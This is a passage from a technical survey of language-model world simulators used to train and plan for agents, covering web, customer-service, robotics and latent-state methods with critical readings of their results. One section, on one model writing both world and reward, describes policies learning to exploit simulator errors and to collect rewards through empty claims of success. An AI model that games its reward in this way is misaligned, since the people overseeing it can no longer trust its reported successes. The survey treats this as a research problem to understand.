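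Coupling the simulator more tightly to the policy matters because a policy makes mistakes that correct solutions don't include. If an agent in the mug game tends to forget to open the valve, it will never encounter a dry tap by imitating correct solutions. It can encounter one in a simulator that responds to each action, provided the simulator captures the valve rule. Once the agent regularly reaches the hall, a simulator trained mostly on kitchen scenes may need new recordings of the hall.

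| System | When the simulator writes | What changes during training | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simia-SFT | Once, whole trajectories at a time | Policy | No reward; the policy imitates trajectories that pass format checks |
| Simia-RL | After every action | Policy | The model that also acts as simulator |
| DreamGym | After every action | Policy, stored examples and task set | The model that also acts as simulator |
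| DynaWeb | After every action, for up to five steps | Policy | A model's assessment of the finished attempt |
| WebEvolver | In one batch, after two rounds on the real web | Policy and simulator | The base model of both policy and simulator |

The boundaries are blurry. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, lists DreamGym among systems whose simulator and agent develop together, because DreamGym's store of examples grows during training.

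### Simia: generating trajectories to imitate

Simia-SFT starts from recorded trajectories, called seeds. A language model first discards seeds that are incomplete, illogical or badly formatted. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one seed, the list of available tools and the rules of the task, and writes a complete new trajectory in a single response, including the results of the agent's tool calls. Finally, a program repairs broken syntax and removes trajectories that call nonexistent tools, but it can't check whether the invented tool results are true.

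Li and colleagues expanded about 5,000 customer-service seeds into 90,000 trajectories, and 76 office seeds into 30,000. They trained Qwen3-8B on the customer-service trajectories and tested it on τ²-Bench, where an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Its average success rate rose from 23.8% to 49.3%, compared with 35.7% after training on the seeds alone.

Part of this gain probably comes from copying a better agent. GPT-5 and o4-mini generated the agent's turns as well as the environment's, and they score 67.6% and 63.2% on τ²-Bench themselves. A Qwen2.5-7B agent reached 40.2% on the shop tasks after training on 15,000 trajectories from GPT-5, and 28.7% after training on the same number from o4-mini. GPT-5 could be the better simulator, the better agent to imitate, or both.

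*From Word to World* gives more direct evidence about simulated environments. Li and colleagues used the same procedure to fine-tune one agent on 1,000 successful trajectories from the real environment and another on 1,000 from their simulator. The two agents performed about equally well on both SciWorld and WebShop. However, the simulator itself had learned from tens of thousands of real trajectories.

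### Simia-RL and the OfficeBench comparison

Simia-RL trains the fine-tuned model further with GRPO. After each action, o4-mini generates the environment's response. At the end of each attempt, it gives a reward of 1 or 0 based on the whole history. Training lasts 64 steps, with 16 attempts per task.

On τ²-Bench this second stage added little, because most of the improvement had already come from imitation. Qwen3-8B went from 49.3% to 51.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.1% to 42.8%.

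The comparison with training in the real environment used OfficeBench, a set of tasks in programs such as Word, Excel and email. The agent trained on tasks involving one application and was tested on tasks involving two or three. All scores are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Simia-SFT only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then RL in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
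| Then RL in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the simulator's advantage to its error messages. OfficeBench returns short, fixed messages when an action fails. In one of their examples, the simulator instead returned a message explaining that a meeting clashed with a lunch break, and the agent then corrected its plan. If they are right, the simulator helped because its feedback was more useful than the real environment's, not because it was accurate. A developer could get some of the same benefit by rewriting the real error messages.

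The result is also weaker than it looks. The reported percentages suggest that each test set has only about fifty tasks, so the two kinds of training would differ by two or three tasks in each. Also, although the abstract describes simulation without real test data, the OfficeBench prompt has a field for the task's data. With that field filled in, o4-mini could read a file's contents instead of guessing them from general knowledge.

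For the customer-service tasks, the simulator's prompt contains a reference conversation. If the agent requests something that appears there, the simulator copies the recorded answer. Otherwise, it invents a reasonable one. The further a policy departs from the reference, the more of the data it receives is therefore invented.

### How DreamGym works

DreamGym uses a single fine-tuned model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, to predict both the next state and the reward. The model learns from a few thousand recorded trajectories per environment, for example 3,600 for WebShop and 4,800 for WebArena, a set of realistic, self-hosted websites.

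The simulator writes simplified web pages, called abstract states. For a shopping site, it lists the products and buttons and leaves out page headers and code. This makes prediction easier and uses fewer tokens. When the agent later works on real pages, a filter has to reduce them to the same form. For WebArena, the filter is a language model that picks the three to ten most relevant elements. It is also prompted to write a sentence on what should happen next, so it does some of the agent's planning.

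**Reasoning before each prediction.** The simulator first writes an explanation of what the action should cause, then the new state and reward. To create training data, a stronger language model adds such an explanation to every recorded transition. The loss for one transition is

L = − log p(R* | x) − log p(s′ | x, R*)

where R* is the explanation, s′ is the recorded next state, and x contains the history, the action, the task and some retrieved examples. The second term teaches the model to make the state follow from the explanation. In the mug game, a useful R* would be "the valve is still shut, so no water can reach the tap".

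Because x includes the task, the simulator can make the right product appear whenever the agent's search seems reasonable, even if the real shop would not list it. A real shop's results depend on the search and the catalogue, not on which product the customer has in mind. But the instructions for writing WebShop explanations suggest saying whether a results page should contain the target product, given the agent's search.

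**Retrieval of similar transitions.** Before each prediction, DreamGym turns the current state and action into a vector, finds the stored transitions with the most similar vectors, and adds them to the prompt. The store begins with real transitions, and Chen and colleagues add simulated ones during training. This keeps the examples close to what the current policy does, but a wrong prediction can enter the store and become an example for later predictions.

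**New tasks of the right difficulty.** The same model also writes variations of existing tasks. For instance, it might turn a request to list living-room furniture by price into a search for discounted sofas under $500. To choose which tasks to vary, DreamGym computes the variance of the rewards from n attempts:

V = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

where r̄ is the mean reward. Take a group of eight attempts:

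- With 0 successes, r̄ = 0 and every reward equals the mean, so V = 0.
- With 4 successes, r̄ = 0.5. Every reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so V = 8 × 0.25 / 8 = 0.25.
- With 8 successes, r̄ = 1 and again V = 0.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to r̄(1 − r̄), which is largest when half the attempts succeed. Tasks with this success rate are also useful for GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts with equal rewards. DreamGym limits the share of generated tasks in each round so that the original tasks remain well represented.

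High variance can also come from an unreliable simulator. Suppose the agent never opens the valve, but the simulator lets the tap run anyway in half of the attempts. V is then 0.25, so DreamGym would treat the task as ideal practice and generate more like it, and the agent would be learning from the simulator's random errors.

### What DreamGym's ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove one component and measure how much performance drops. Chen and colleagues report these success rates:

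| Version | WebShop | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Full DreamGym | 63.9% | 13.3% |
| Without retrieved experience | 59.2% | 9.7% |
| Without generated tasks | 57.3% | 7.3% |
| Without reasoning | 55.8% | 7.3% |

Reasoning matters most on WebShop, where removing it lowers performance by 8.1 points. On WebArena, removing either the reasoning or the new tasks lowers the success rate from 13.3% to 7.3%, or from 22 solved tasks to 12 out of 165. With so few tasks, it is uncertain which components matter most on WebArena, although every removal made the agent worse on both tests.

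GPT-4o's grades for 100 simulated trajectories from different versions help to explain the drops. Without reasoning, the states contained less useful information and more invented facts. Without the interaction history, they became less consistent from step to step.

The simulator needed fairly little training data. On WebShop, agents trained in a simulator that had learned from 10,000 transitions succeeded more than half the time. Even with a 3-billion-parameter simulator, agents succeeded about 55% of the time after it had trained on 20,000 transitions. With the full system, WebShop agents performed nearly as well as agents trained in the real environment.

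### DynaWeb: mixing in real demonstrations

DynaWeb tests how much real data the loop needs. Its policy starts as NNetNav, an 8-billion-parameter web agent already trained on recorded trajectories. The simulator is GPT-oss-120b, fine-tuned on trajectories from the same source. Ding and colleagues limit simulated attempts to five steps and start them from random points in the recordings, so the agent also practises the later stages of long tasks.

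DynaWeb also replaces half of the simulated attempts with recorded expert trajectories. These correct the simulator's errors, and an expert success gives the policy something to learn from when every simulated attempt at a task fails. DynaWeb is therefore partly imitation learning.

The success rate on WebArena rose from 15.8% for NNetNav to 31.0%. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, it rose from 28.9% to 38.7%. WebRL, a reinforcement learning method that collects experience from online websites, reached 26.7% on WebArena and 32.6% on WebVoyager.

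When the agent trained only in the simulator, without any expert trajectories, it tended to do worse than NNetNav, which means the training undid some of what it had learned from real recordings. With about 40% real trajectories it did much better, and adding more helped only a little.

Fine-tuning the simulator also helped substantially. When Ding and colleagues used GPT-oss-120b as the simulator without fine-tuning it, WebArena success fell from 31.0% to 20.9%. Both versions were the same size and had the same general knowledge, so the ten-point difference came from learning how these websites respond.

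Simulated attempts of four or five steps worked best. Shorter ones ended before the agent could finish anything useful, and longer ones contained too many errors. The simulator matched 97% of small changes to a page. But about 36% of actions loaded a different page, and about 12% of its predictions of those pages were completely wrong, so roughly 4% of all steps went badly wrong. If such errors are independent, about 20% of five-step attempts contain at least one.

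### WebEvolver: retraining the simulator

WebEvolver starts both the policy and the simulator from Llama-3.3-70B. In the first round, the agent attempts 1,516 tasks on real websites, and the original Llama model judges which attempts succeeded. Fang and colleagues fine-tune the policy on the successes and train the simulator to predict the pages in the collected trajectories. They then repeat the process with the improved policy.

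The agent's success rate on WebVoyager rose from 33.0% to 38.7% after the first round of practice on the real web, but the second and third rounds brought no further improvement (38.2% and 38.7%). Fang and colleagues therefore had the agent retry the tasks it had failed, using the simulator for up to seven steps. If the Llama judge accepted an attempt, they added it to the training data. The final policy reached 42.5%, compared with 39.0% when the synthetic trajectories were made without a simulator.

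Retraining improved the simulator, raising GPT-4o's overall rating of its pages from 38.8% before training to 51.8% after two rounds. The rating was 72.9% for the first simulated step but only about 45% from the third step on, so much of a seven-step trajectory is unreliable.

Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages do little harm, because the agent has to learn how to choose actions, not what a particular page contains. Invented pages may even provide more varied practice. For example, the simulator correctly filled in GitHub's "sort by" menu although its fine-tuning data contained no example of that menu opened.

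This argument is reasonable for general skills such as using a menu. But the way the trajectories were selected makes the errors worse. The agent had already failed all the tasks on the real web, and only simulated successes entered the training data. An attempt can pass this filter because the agent found a better solution, or because the simulator generated an unrealistic page that made the task easier. The improvement on real websites suggests that enough of the successes were useful, but it does not show how many were genuine, or how much of the gain came from retraining the simulator instead of using a fixed one.

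### When one model writes the world and the reward

DreamGym and Simia-RL use the same model to simulate what happens and to evaluate whether the agent succeeded, so errors in the simulation and the evaluation are more likely to agree. For example, if the model lacks the valve rule, it describes the mug as clean after "wash mug" and then rewards the agent for putting a clean mug on the table, with no later step to reveal the mistake.

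The false solution can have a higher return than the correct one. When the mug is in the cupboard, skipping the valve shortens the solution from six commands to five. With γ = 0.9, the false solution's simulated return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, compared with 0.59 for the solution that works in the real game. Reinforcement learning would then teach an agent that already opens the valve to stop doing so.

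Using a different model as judge solves only part of the problem. A second model may detect that the agent never put the mug on the table, or that it only announced success. But if the simulated history wrongly describes the mug as clean, even a perfectly careful judge will accept that it is clean. To catch this error, the judge needs information from outside the simulation, such as the rules of the game or the result of replaying the actions in the real environment.

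The reward instructions in Simia-RL address the first kind of error. For office tasks, o4-mini must not accept the agent's claim that it has finished. For customer service, the reward must be 0 if the agent completes the request but breaks the company's rules. Such instructions are sensible because a policy could learn to earn rewards with empty phrases about success, as the Qwen Team's simulator learned to win points from a judge.

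The gains on real OfficeBench tasks suggest that this did not dominate Simia's training. But the policy might have found and exploited more weaknesses if it had trained for longer than 64 steps.

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical condition under which simulated training must help in the real environment. The real improvement is at least

simulated gain − penalty for changing the policy − 2 [ ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ R_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² ]

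ε_R is the simulator's largest reward error in any state, ε_P is its largest error in the probabilities of the next state, and R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the last term is 20ε_R + 360ε_P, which is at least 3.6 even if ε_P is only 0.01. In a task with a single final reward of 1, no policy can improve by more than 1, so the formula can't guarantee any improvement.

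Chen and colleagues take the result to mean that a simulator needs accurate rewards and plausible transitions, not an exact copy of the environment. The formula is stricter, because ε_P compares the full probability distributions over next states, and even a harmless rewording counts as an error. The practical case for DreamGym therefore depends on its experiments.

### Looking ahead before acting

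A simulator can also help an agent after training, through decision-time planning, in which the agent tries out actions in the simulator before taking a real one. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) introduced this approach for web agents based on language models, using a simulator trained to describe how a page will change. WebDreamer does this without training a simulator. According to a survey by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o briefly describes the page that each candidate action would lead to, and the agent uses these descriptions to choose an action.

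Fang and colleagues compared WebDreamer with look-ahead in their own fine-tuned simulator. In both methods, the final WebEvolver policy proposed up to three actions at each step, and GPT-4o scored the predicted results. The second benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, also uses real websites.

| Method | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 42.5% | 22.6% |
| WebDreamer | 44.6% | 22.6% |
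| Fine-tuned simulator, one step | 46.2% | 28.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, two steps | 51.4% | 24.5% |

The fine-tuned simulator did better on both benchmarks, but the evidence from Mind2Web-Live is much weaker because the test has only 53 tasks and the gap between one and two simulated steps is two tasks. On WebVoyager, the second step added about five points. Fang and colleagues found that a third step helped little, which fits the drop in the quality of predicted pages. Looking two steps ahead for three actions takes six simulator calls before each real action, plus calls to the policy and the scoring model.

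Many actions don't need this much thought. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, let the agent choose how many steps to imagine, including none. To create training examples for this choice, they take a recorded expert action a* and find the number of steps k that maximises

log p(a* | state, k imagined steps) − λk

The first term measures how much the imagined future helps the policy choose the expert's action, and λ is a penalty for each step. Suppose the log-probabilities of that action for zero, one, two and three steps are −1.2, −0.7, −0.4 and −0.35, and λ is 0.1. The scores are then −1.2, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.65, so the best choice is two steps. A third step would raise the log-probability by only 0.05, which is less than the penalty. Reinforcement learning then refines both the choice of k and the policy.

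On ALFWorld, this method succeeded in 88.6% of tasks with Qwen3-8B, compared with 70.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on expert actions. A version that left the policy's weights unchanged raised success from 19.3% to 41.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute that gain entirely to imagined trajectories, but their simulator was trained on recordings of ALFWorld and the unassisted agent was not, so look-ahead also gave the agent access to what the simulator had learned.

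When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of imagined steps, the agent succeeded most often with three. The predicted states became less accurate with every additional step, so beyond three the errors outweighed the benefit of planning further ahead. Letting the agent choose the number of steps gave higher success and used fewer tokens.

### Checking a purchase before making it

An agent can also use the simulator only for actions it can't undo. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so a wrong purchase means failure. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had agents simulate the purchase first. If the simulator predicted success, the agent bought the product; otherwise, it kept shopping. The table shows success rates for different limits on the number of checks.

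| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
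| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

Every agent did better with checks than without, but more checks did not always help. The average over the seven agents rose from 30.2% to 34.7% with up to two checks, then fell to 33.7% with up to 50. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-turbo. For the other six agents, allowing up to two checks added an average of 2.7 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the history the agent reads, leading it to act in ways the simulator predicts less well. False alarms may also contribute. If the simulator wrongly rejects the right product, an agent limited to two checks can soon buy it anyway, while one limited to 50 may keep looking and settle on something worse.

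## Language-model rollouts for robots and other numeric control tasks

Games, websites and terminals produce text, which a language model can read and write directly. A robot's state is a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and its actions are often numbers too. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner often used as a test, has 18 numbers in its state and 6 in its action. The policy is usually a small neural network, because it has to choose an action many times a second. To provide training data for this policy, a language model needs a way to take in and produce numbers.

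### Writing a state as digits

The simplest way is to write the numbers out. Suppose a cart moves along a track between −2 and 2 metres, at speeds between −5 and 5 metres per second. To write a value x in three digits, one scales its range to 0–999 and rounds:

n = round( 999 (x − low) / (high − low) )

The reverse conversion is low + n (high − low) / 999.

| | Position (m) | Velocity (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
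| Real value | 0.7364 | −1.2830 |
| Text | 683 | 371 |
| Converted back | 0.7347 | −1.2863 |
| Error | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |

The rounding error is at most half a rounding interval, or 0.002 metres for the position, but this can still hide slow movement. If the cart moves at 0.1 metres per second and each time step lasts 0.02 seconds, the cart travels 0.002 metres per time step. The written position then changes only about every second time step, so the cart seems to keep stopping and starting.

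The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, has a single token for each number from 0 to 999. With a separator, each value takes two tokens, so the cart's state takes four. The states in a HalfCheetah episode take 18 values × 2 tokens × 1,000 steps = 36,000 tokens. A tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits would double this. Writing six digits per value would make the rounding error about a thousand times smaller but would take three Llama 3 tokens per value instead of two.

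Digits are one of many possible encodings. Wu and colleagues' RLVR-World method turns every kind of state and action into tokens, using a different encoding for each kind of data.

### DICL: continuing a series of numbers

*Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models* (Benechehab, Attia El Hili and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama 3 models to predict a robot's movements without changing the models' weights. The prompt contains past values of one quantity, rescaled to three-digit numbers, and the model continues the series. In the paper's example, the smallest value becomes 150 and the largest 850, which leaves room for predictions outside the range seen so far. Because each value is one token, the model's probabilities for the number tokens also show how uncertain the prediction is.

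The method relies on the model's ability to continue patterns. When Benechehab and colleagues gave Llama 3 the angle of HalfCheetah's front thigh, the model's attention linked each peak to earlier peaks. The prompt contains only digits, so the model cannot use what it may have learned about legs or gravity. It needs about 70 steps of context before its predictions become useful.

Predicting each number separately ignores that joints move together. Disentangled In-Context Learning (DICL) therefore first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which combines the original numbers into new ones that are not linearly correlated.

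For example, two joints, a and b, might usually move together and have angles of 0.30 and 0.34 relative to their averages. PCA could replace these angles with (a + b)/√2 = 0.453 and (a − b)/√2 = −0.028. Nearly all the movement is in the first number, so DICL can drop the second and predict only the first. If the model predicts 0.50, reversing the calculation gives 0.354 for both joints. This halves the number of series to predict, but PCA captures only linear relationships between joints.

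DICL has two versions. DICL-(s) uses only states, while DICL-(s, a) also includes actions in the numbers that PCA combines and the model predicts. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and real values, on recorded episodes from seven control tasks.

| Method | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state number separately | 3.84 | 3.75 | 3.92 |
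| DICL-(s) | 3.89 | 3.70 | 3.59 |
| DICL-(s, a) | 4.49 | 4.18 | 4.28 |

A small neural network trained on the same context scored 4.06, even though it received the real future actions. DICL-(s) beat the network with every model, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval is ±0.33 for the best DICL score and ±0.59 for the network. PCA had little effect on accuracy, so its clearer benefit is reduced computation. Using a model with 70 times as many parameters also made little difference.

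DICL-(s, a) was less accurate because it also has to predict the agent's actions, but its uncertainty estimates were better. Its calibration error, where 0 is perfect, averaged 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.55 for the small network. Benechehab and colleagues call the language models well calibrated, which fits the single HalfCheetah joint they plot better than it fits these averages.

### Using DICL's predictions to train a policy

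DICL-(s) predicts what will happen if the current policy continues, averaged over the actions that policy might take. It can't predict the result of one particular action, so it is not a full world model.

Benechehab and colleagues still use it to train a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free algorithm that stores past transitions and reuses them for many updates. SAC is off-policy, meaning that it can learn from transitions that its current policy did not produce. The combined method, DICL-SAC, takes a real trajectory and adds imagined transitions of the form

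(sₜ, ãₜ, rₜ, ŝₜ₊₁)

where sₜ is a real state, rₜ is the recorded reward and ŝₜ₊₁ is the language model's prediction of the next state. The action ãₜ is a new sample from the policy, so it is neither the action that earned the reward nor one that the prediction took into account.

This does little harm if the policy would choose almost the same action each time. But if it pushes a pendulum left or right with equal probability, half of the imagined left pushes will be paired with a movement that follows a right push. SAC would learn from these transitions that the direction of the push makes no difference. The problem is likely to be worst early in training, when the policy is trying many actions, which is also when Benechehab and colleagues expect the extra data to help most.

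In tests on three simulated tasks with a 1-billion-parameter language model, DICL-SAC learned moderately faster than SAC at the start of training on Pendulum and HalfCheetah, but its results on Hopper, a one-legged robot, were noisy. Performance fell as the share of model-generated data increased, especially on HalfCheetah. DICL-SAC predicts only one step from each real state to limit computation. Longer rollouts would also weaken its theoretical guarantee, because the bound on the error grows with the square of the rollout's length.

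Letting the policy act inside the simulator would take far more model calls. DICL-(s) can predict every step of a recorded trajectory in parallel, so 18 state numbers require 18 calls, or 9 after PCA. If the actions can change, the steps must be predicted one after another, and a 1,000-step rollout would take up to 18,000 calls. Benechehab and colleagues consider this infeasible for many applications.

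Predicting what the current policy will do is better suited to policy evaluation, which doesn't require trying other actions. Benechehab and colleagues ran a policy for 500 real steps and had the language model predict the rewards for the remaining 500. On Hopper, DICL estimated the policy's return about as accurately as a network trained on transitions from the same policy. On HalfCheetah, predicting the rewards alone, without PCA, worked much better than either DICL or the network.

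### KALM: imagining rollouts for new goals

*KALM* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses more of what a language model learned from text. Suppose a robot has recordings of moving one ball next to another, and a user asks it to gather all the balls together. The recordings contain the necessary movements but no example of the whole task. KALM fine-tunes a language model to generate such an example, then trains a small policy on it.

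KALM represents a whole state as one embedding, a vector of the same size as the one for a word, instead of writing its numbers as digits. Pang and colleagues add layers to Llama-2-7B that convert states into embeddings and other layers that convert the model's output back into states. Actions have their own layers. A state with 91 numbers therefore takes one position in the input instead of 182, and its numbers are not rounded to 1,000 levels. But the new layers start untrained, so the model has to learn what every number means from the recordings.

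The recordings consist of 100,000 rollouts, each with a sentence describing its goal. Pang and colleagues use them to train the model to predict the next state from a state and an action, describe a rollout in words, and generate a rollout for a given goal. They then give the model an opening state and a new goal, and it generates the whole sequence of actions and states, acting as both agent and environment, as GPT-5 did in Simia-SFT.

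The environment's reward function scores the simulated states, so the language model doesn't have to judge its own simulation. But the function has to cover the new goal, and it can still reward an impossible state. For example, if the model predicts five balls in the same place, the function will count them as gathered together.

The policy then learns by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed dataset and no further interaction. Each batch is half real and half imagined data. The simplest algorithm, behaviour cloning (BC), copies the actions in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) also learns from the rewards, but lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the data, because errors in those estimates could make a bad action look good.

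### What KALM gained

Pang and colleagues tested KALM in two simulated environments. In CLEVR-Robot, the agent moves five coloured balls. The state contains their positions, and there are 40 possible actions. In Meta-World, a robot arm handles objects such as doors and drawers. New goals come in three levels:

- Rephrased goals describe a familiar task in different words.
- Easy goals require a new but simple behaviour, such as moving one ball forward.
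- Hard goals combine several behaviours, such as arranging five balls in a line.

KALM's main result is a 46% success rate on 1,400 new goals in CLEVR-Robot, compared with 26% for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. The 46% figure is probably for rephrased goals, because it is higher than any score in the paper's charts for easy or hard goals. Averaged over rephrased, easy and hard goals, CQL's success rate rose from 15.5% to 27.1% with KALM. Success on hard goals stayed below 10%.

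Some of KALM's gain may come from additional real data. Pang and colleagues report that the baseline policies learned from 6,400 recorded rollouts, while the language model learned from all 100,000. An earlier version of the paper gives 100,000 for the baselines as well. If the 6,400 figure is right, KALM also had access to real experience that the baselines lacked.

The comparison with COMBO is better evidence that pretraining helps. COMBO, an offline method that learns its world models from scratch, did well on familiar and rephrased goals but poorly on easy and hard ones. Pang and colleagues attribute this to its lack of general knowledge, but COMBO also doesn't generate rollouts for specific new goals, and this could explain part of the difference.

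They also measured how often the imagined rollouts matched their goals, and repeated this after removing parts of the fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning | Rephrased | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 85% | 36% | 28% |
| Without predicting the next state | 83% | 42% | 15% |
| Without describing rollouts | 83% | 39% | 8% |

On hard goals, learning to describe rollouts mattered more than learning to predict the next state. This suggests that the language model helps mainly by connecting unfamiliar instructions with familiar movements and less by predicting physics accurately.

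In the earlier version, *Knowledgeable Agents by Offline Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Rollouts* (2024), Pang and colleagues scored states and actions separately on easy goals. Training improved the states but not the actions, which matched the goal only about 30% of the time. They conclude that the model is better suited to simulating the environment than to acting as the policy. The fine-tuned model also did worse when it chose actions directly than the small policy trained on its rollouts.

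### ImagineBench: imagined and real rollouts compared

*ImagineBench* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies KALM's method to five environments. It adds HalfCheetah, the LIBERO robot-arm tasks, and BabyAI, a small grid world in which an agent finds keys and opens doors. Each environment comes with real rollouts of familiar tasks and imagined rollouts of new ones, so researchers can compare learning algorithms on the same data.

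BabyAI has simple rules, which makes errors easy to count:

| Share of imagined data that passes | Rephrased | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout matches the goal | 88.0% | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| Transition is possible | 96.0% | 82.2% | 72.9% |
| State is legal | 98.5% | 81.1% | 66.8% |

An impossible transition might move the agent several squares at once, and an illegal state might contain two agents. Pang and colleagues consider the hard rollouts basically consistent with the environment's rules. That overstates their consistency, since a third of the states fail the legality test. Still, most failures to match the goal can't come from broken rules alone, because many rollouts are legal but carry out the wrong task.

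Training on imagined rollouts consistently improved performance on new tasks compared with training only on recordings of familiar ones. Pang and colleagues also trained policies on real rollouts of the new tasks to see how much room for improvement remained. On hard tasks, these policies succeeded 64.37% of the time, compared with 35.44% for policies trained on imagined rollouts.

This comparison seems to cover only HalfCheetah, whose hard tasks include running forward and then backward. An average over all five environments could not reach 35%, because success on hard tasks was below 10% in three of the others and LIBERO's new tasks were also difficult for every algorithm. The real rollouts also require an expert that can already perform the new task, a requirement that imagined rollouts are meant to remove.

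In October 2025, the benchmark's code repository, LAMDA-RL's *ImagineBench* (2025), added rollouts from Qwen3-4B, which is newer but smaller than Llama-2-7B. The table shows average success rates for the three algorithms tested in all five environments. BCQ is another offline method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

| Algorithm | Source of rollouts | Rephrased | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
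| BC | Llama-2-7B | 50.7% | 35.2% | 12.7% |
| BC | Qwen3-4B | 51.0% | 26.0% | 9.9% |
| BCQ | Llama-2-7B | 42.1% | 26.4% | 11.6% |
| BCQ | Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 29.5% | 8.6% |
| CQL | Llama-2-7B | 37.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |
| CQL | Qwen3-4B | 35.8% | 16.3% | 9.6% |

LAMDA-RL concludes that a larger model leads to higher scores. This is true of the hard tasks, but the two models differ in more than size, and BCQ did better on easy tasks with the smaller one. The results suggest that a newer language model is not necessarily better at generating numeric rollouts. Both models are far less capable than the best ones available in 2026, so it is unknown whether those would do much better.

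BC had the highest score in most of these comparisons, even though it ignores rewards. The algorithms that use rewards may be gaining little from them because the imagined states are wrong. *ImagineBench* suggests filtering out bad rollouts or checking them in a physics simulator. A physics check would remove physically impossible states, but it wouldn't catch a physically possible rollout of the wrong task.

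### LWM-DPO: planning states without actions

Since KALM's model was better at producing states than actions, one option is to let the language model produce only the states. *Decoupled Planning and Execution with LLM-Driven World Models for Efficient Task Planning* introduces LWM-DPO, which does this for robotics tasks. The language model plans the sequence of states, and a program gives it feedback to keep the plan consistent. A separate, smaller policy learns to carry out the plan. The method needs only a few examples and no fine-tuning of the language model.

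For a cart that has to reach the end of its track, the plan might list positions of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres, and the policy would determine how hard to push. The language model then does not have to predict motor commands, but the plan can still include states that the robot cannot reach in time.

The abstract reports an 11.3-fold improvement in sample efficiency over baseline reinforcement learning after 10,000 steps, and success rates of 91.2% and 8.1% in changing environments. The improvement appears to be the ratio of these success rates, since 91.2 divided by 8.1 is 11.26.

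Sample efficiency normally compares how many steps two methods need to reach the same success rate. The 11.3-fold ratio compares success rates at 10,000 steps, so it doesn't show that LWM-DPO needs 11.3 times fewer steps, although the gap of 83 percentage points is impressive. If the baseline needed 30,000 steps to reach 91.2%, LWM-DPO would be three times as sample-efficient at that level, and if it needed a million, 100 times. The ratio of success rates at 10,000 steps would be 11.3 in both cases. That ratio also depends heavily on how weak the baseline is. With a baseline success rate of 4%, the same method would show a 23-fold improvement.

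### VLGOR: imagining what the robot sees

A state vector gives the positions of objects, but the language model has to learn from the recordings that two solid objects can't occupy the same place. *VLGOR* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows a KALM rollout in which small errors build up until three balls overlap. The VLGOR system, a successor to KALM, uses BAGEL, a model that works with text and images. Given a picture of the scene, an instruction and an opening action, it predicts a later picture and action.

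VLGOR creates new goals by changing one part of an old instruction. For example, "Move the green ball toward the right" can become "Move the blue ball toward the right" or "Move the green ball toward the left." A small policy then learns from a mixture of real and imagined rollouts, as in KALM.

On these altered instructions in CLEVR-Robot, BC succeeded about 15% of the time with real data alone, 33% with KALM and 39% with VLGOR. VLGOR's lead over KALM was larger on hard tasks, where VLGOR reached about 19% with BC and 22% with CQL, while the baselines and KALM versions scored between 1% and 8%. Removing either kind of altered instruction reduced BC's success on hard tasks from 19.3% to 13–14%.

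VLGOR also uses a newer model and a different way of generating goals, so images are probably not the only reason for the improvement. KALM and VLGOR both reached about 41% on rephrased instructions, where the movements are already familiar.

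## Predicting the world in latent vectors

VLGOR predicts a whole image and an LLM simulator generates a whole response, but an agent usually needs only a small part of either. A latent dynamics model instead predicts a compact vector, and the policy learns directly from that vector. Most of these models learn from scratch in a single environment. A few also use language, and some recent ones build on a pretrained model.

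### Why predict a compact state

An Atari frame shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288 numbers, most of which describe a background that never changes. In *JEDI*, Lim, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory and training time a model saves by leaving such detail out. They compared two diffusion models, which turn random noise into a prediction over several passes. DIAMOND predicts the next frame's pixels, while JEDI predicts a latent of 1,024 numbers. Both have 13.5 million parameters, but JEDI uses 43% less GPU memory and cuts the training time for one game from 98 hours to 38. Its scores are competitive with DIAMOND's, although Lim and colleagues reported the better of two training settings for each game, which slightly inflates JEDI's scores.

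A latent can also leave out too much. Zhu gives the extreme case, known as representation collapse, in which an encoder turns every observation into the same vector. The next vector is then perfectly predictable but useless. In a milder case, a latent for the mug game might record only which room the player is in. It would be easy to predict, but the agent couldn't tell from it whether the valve was open.

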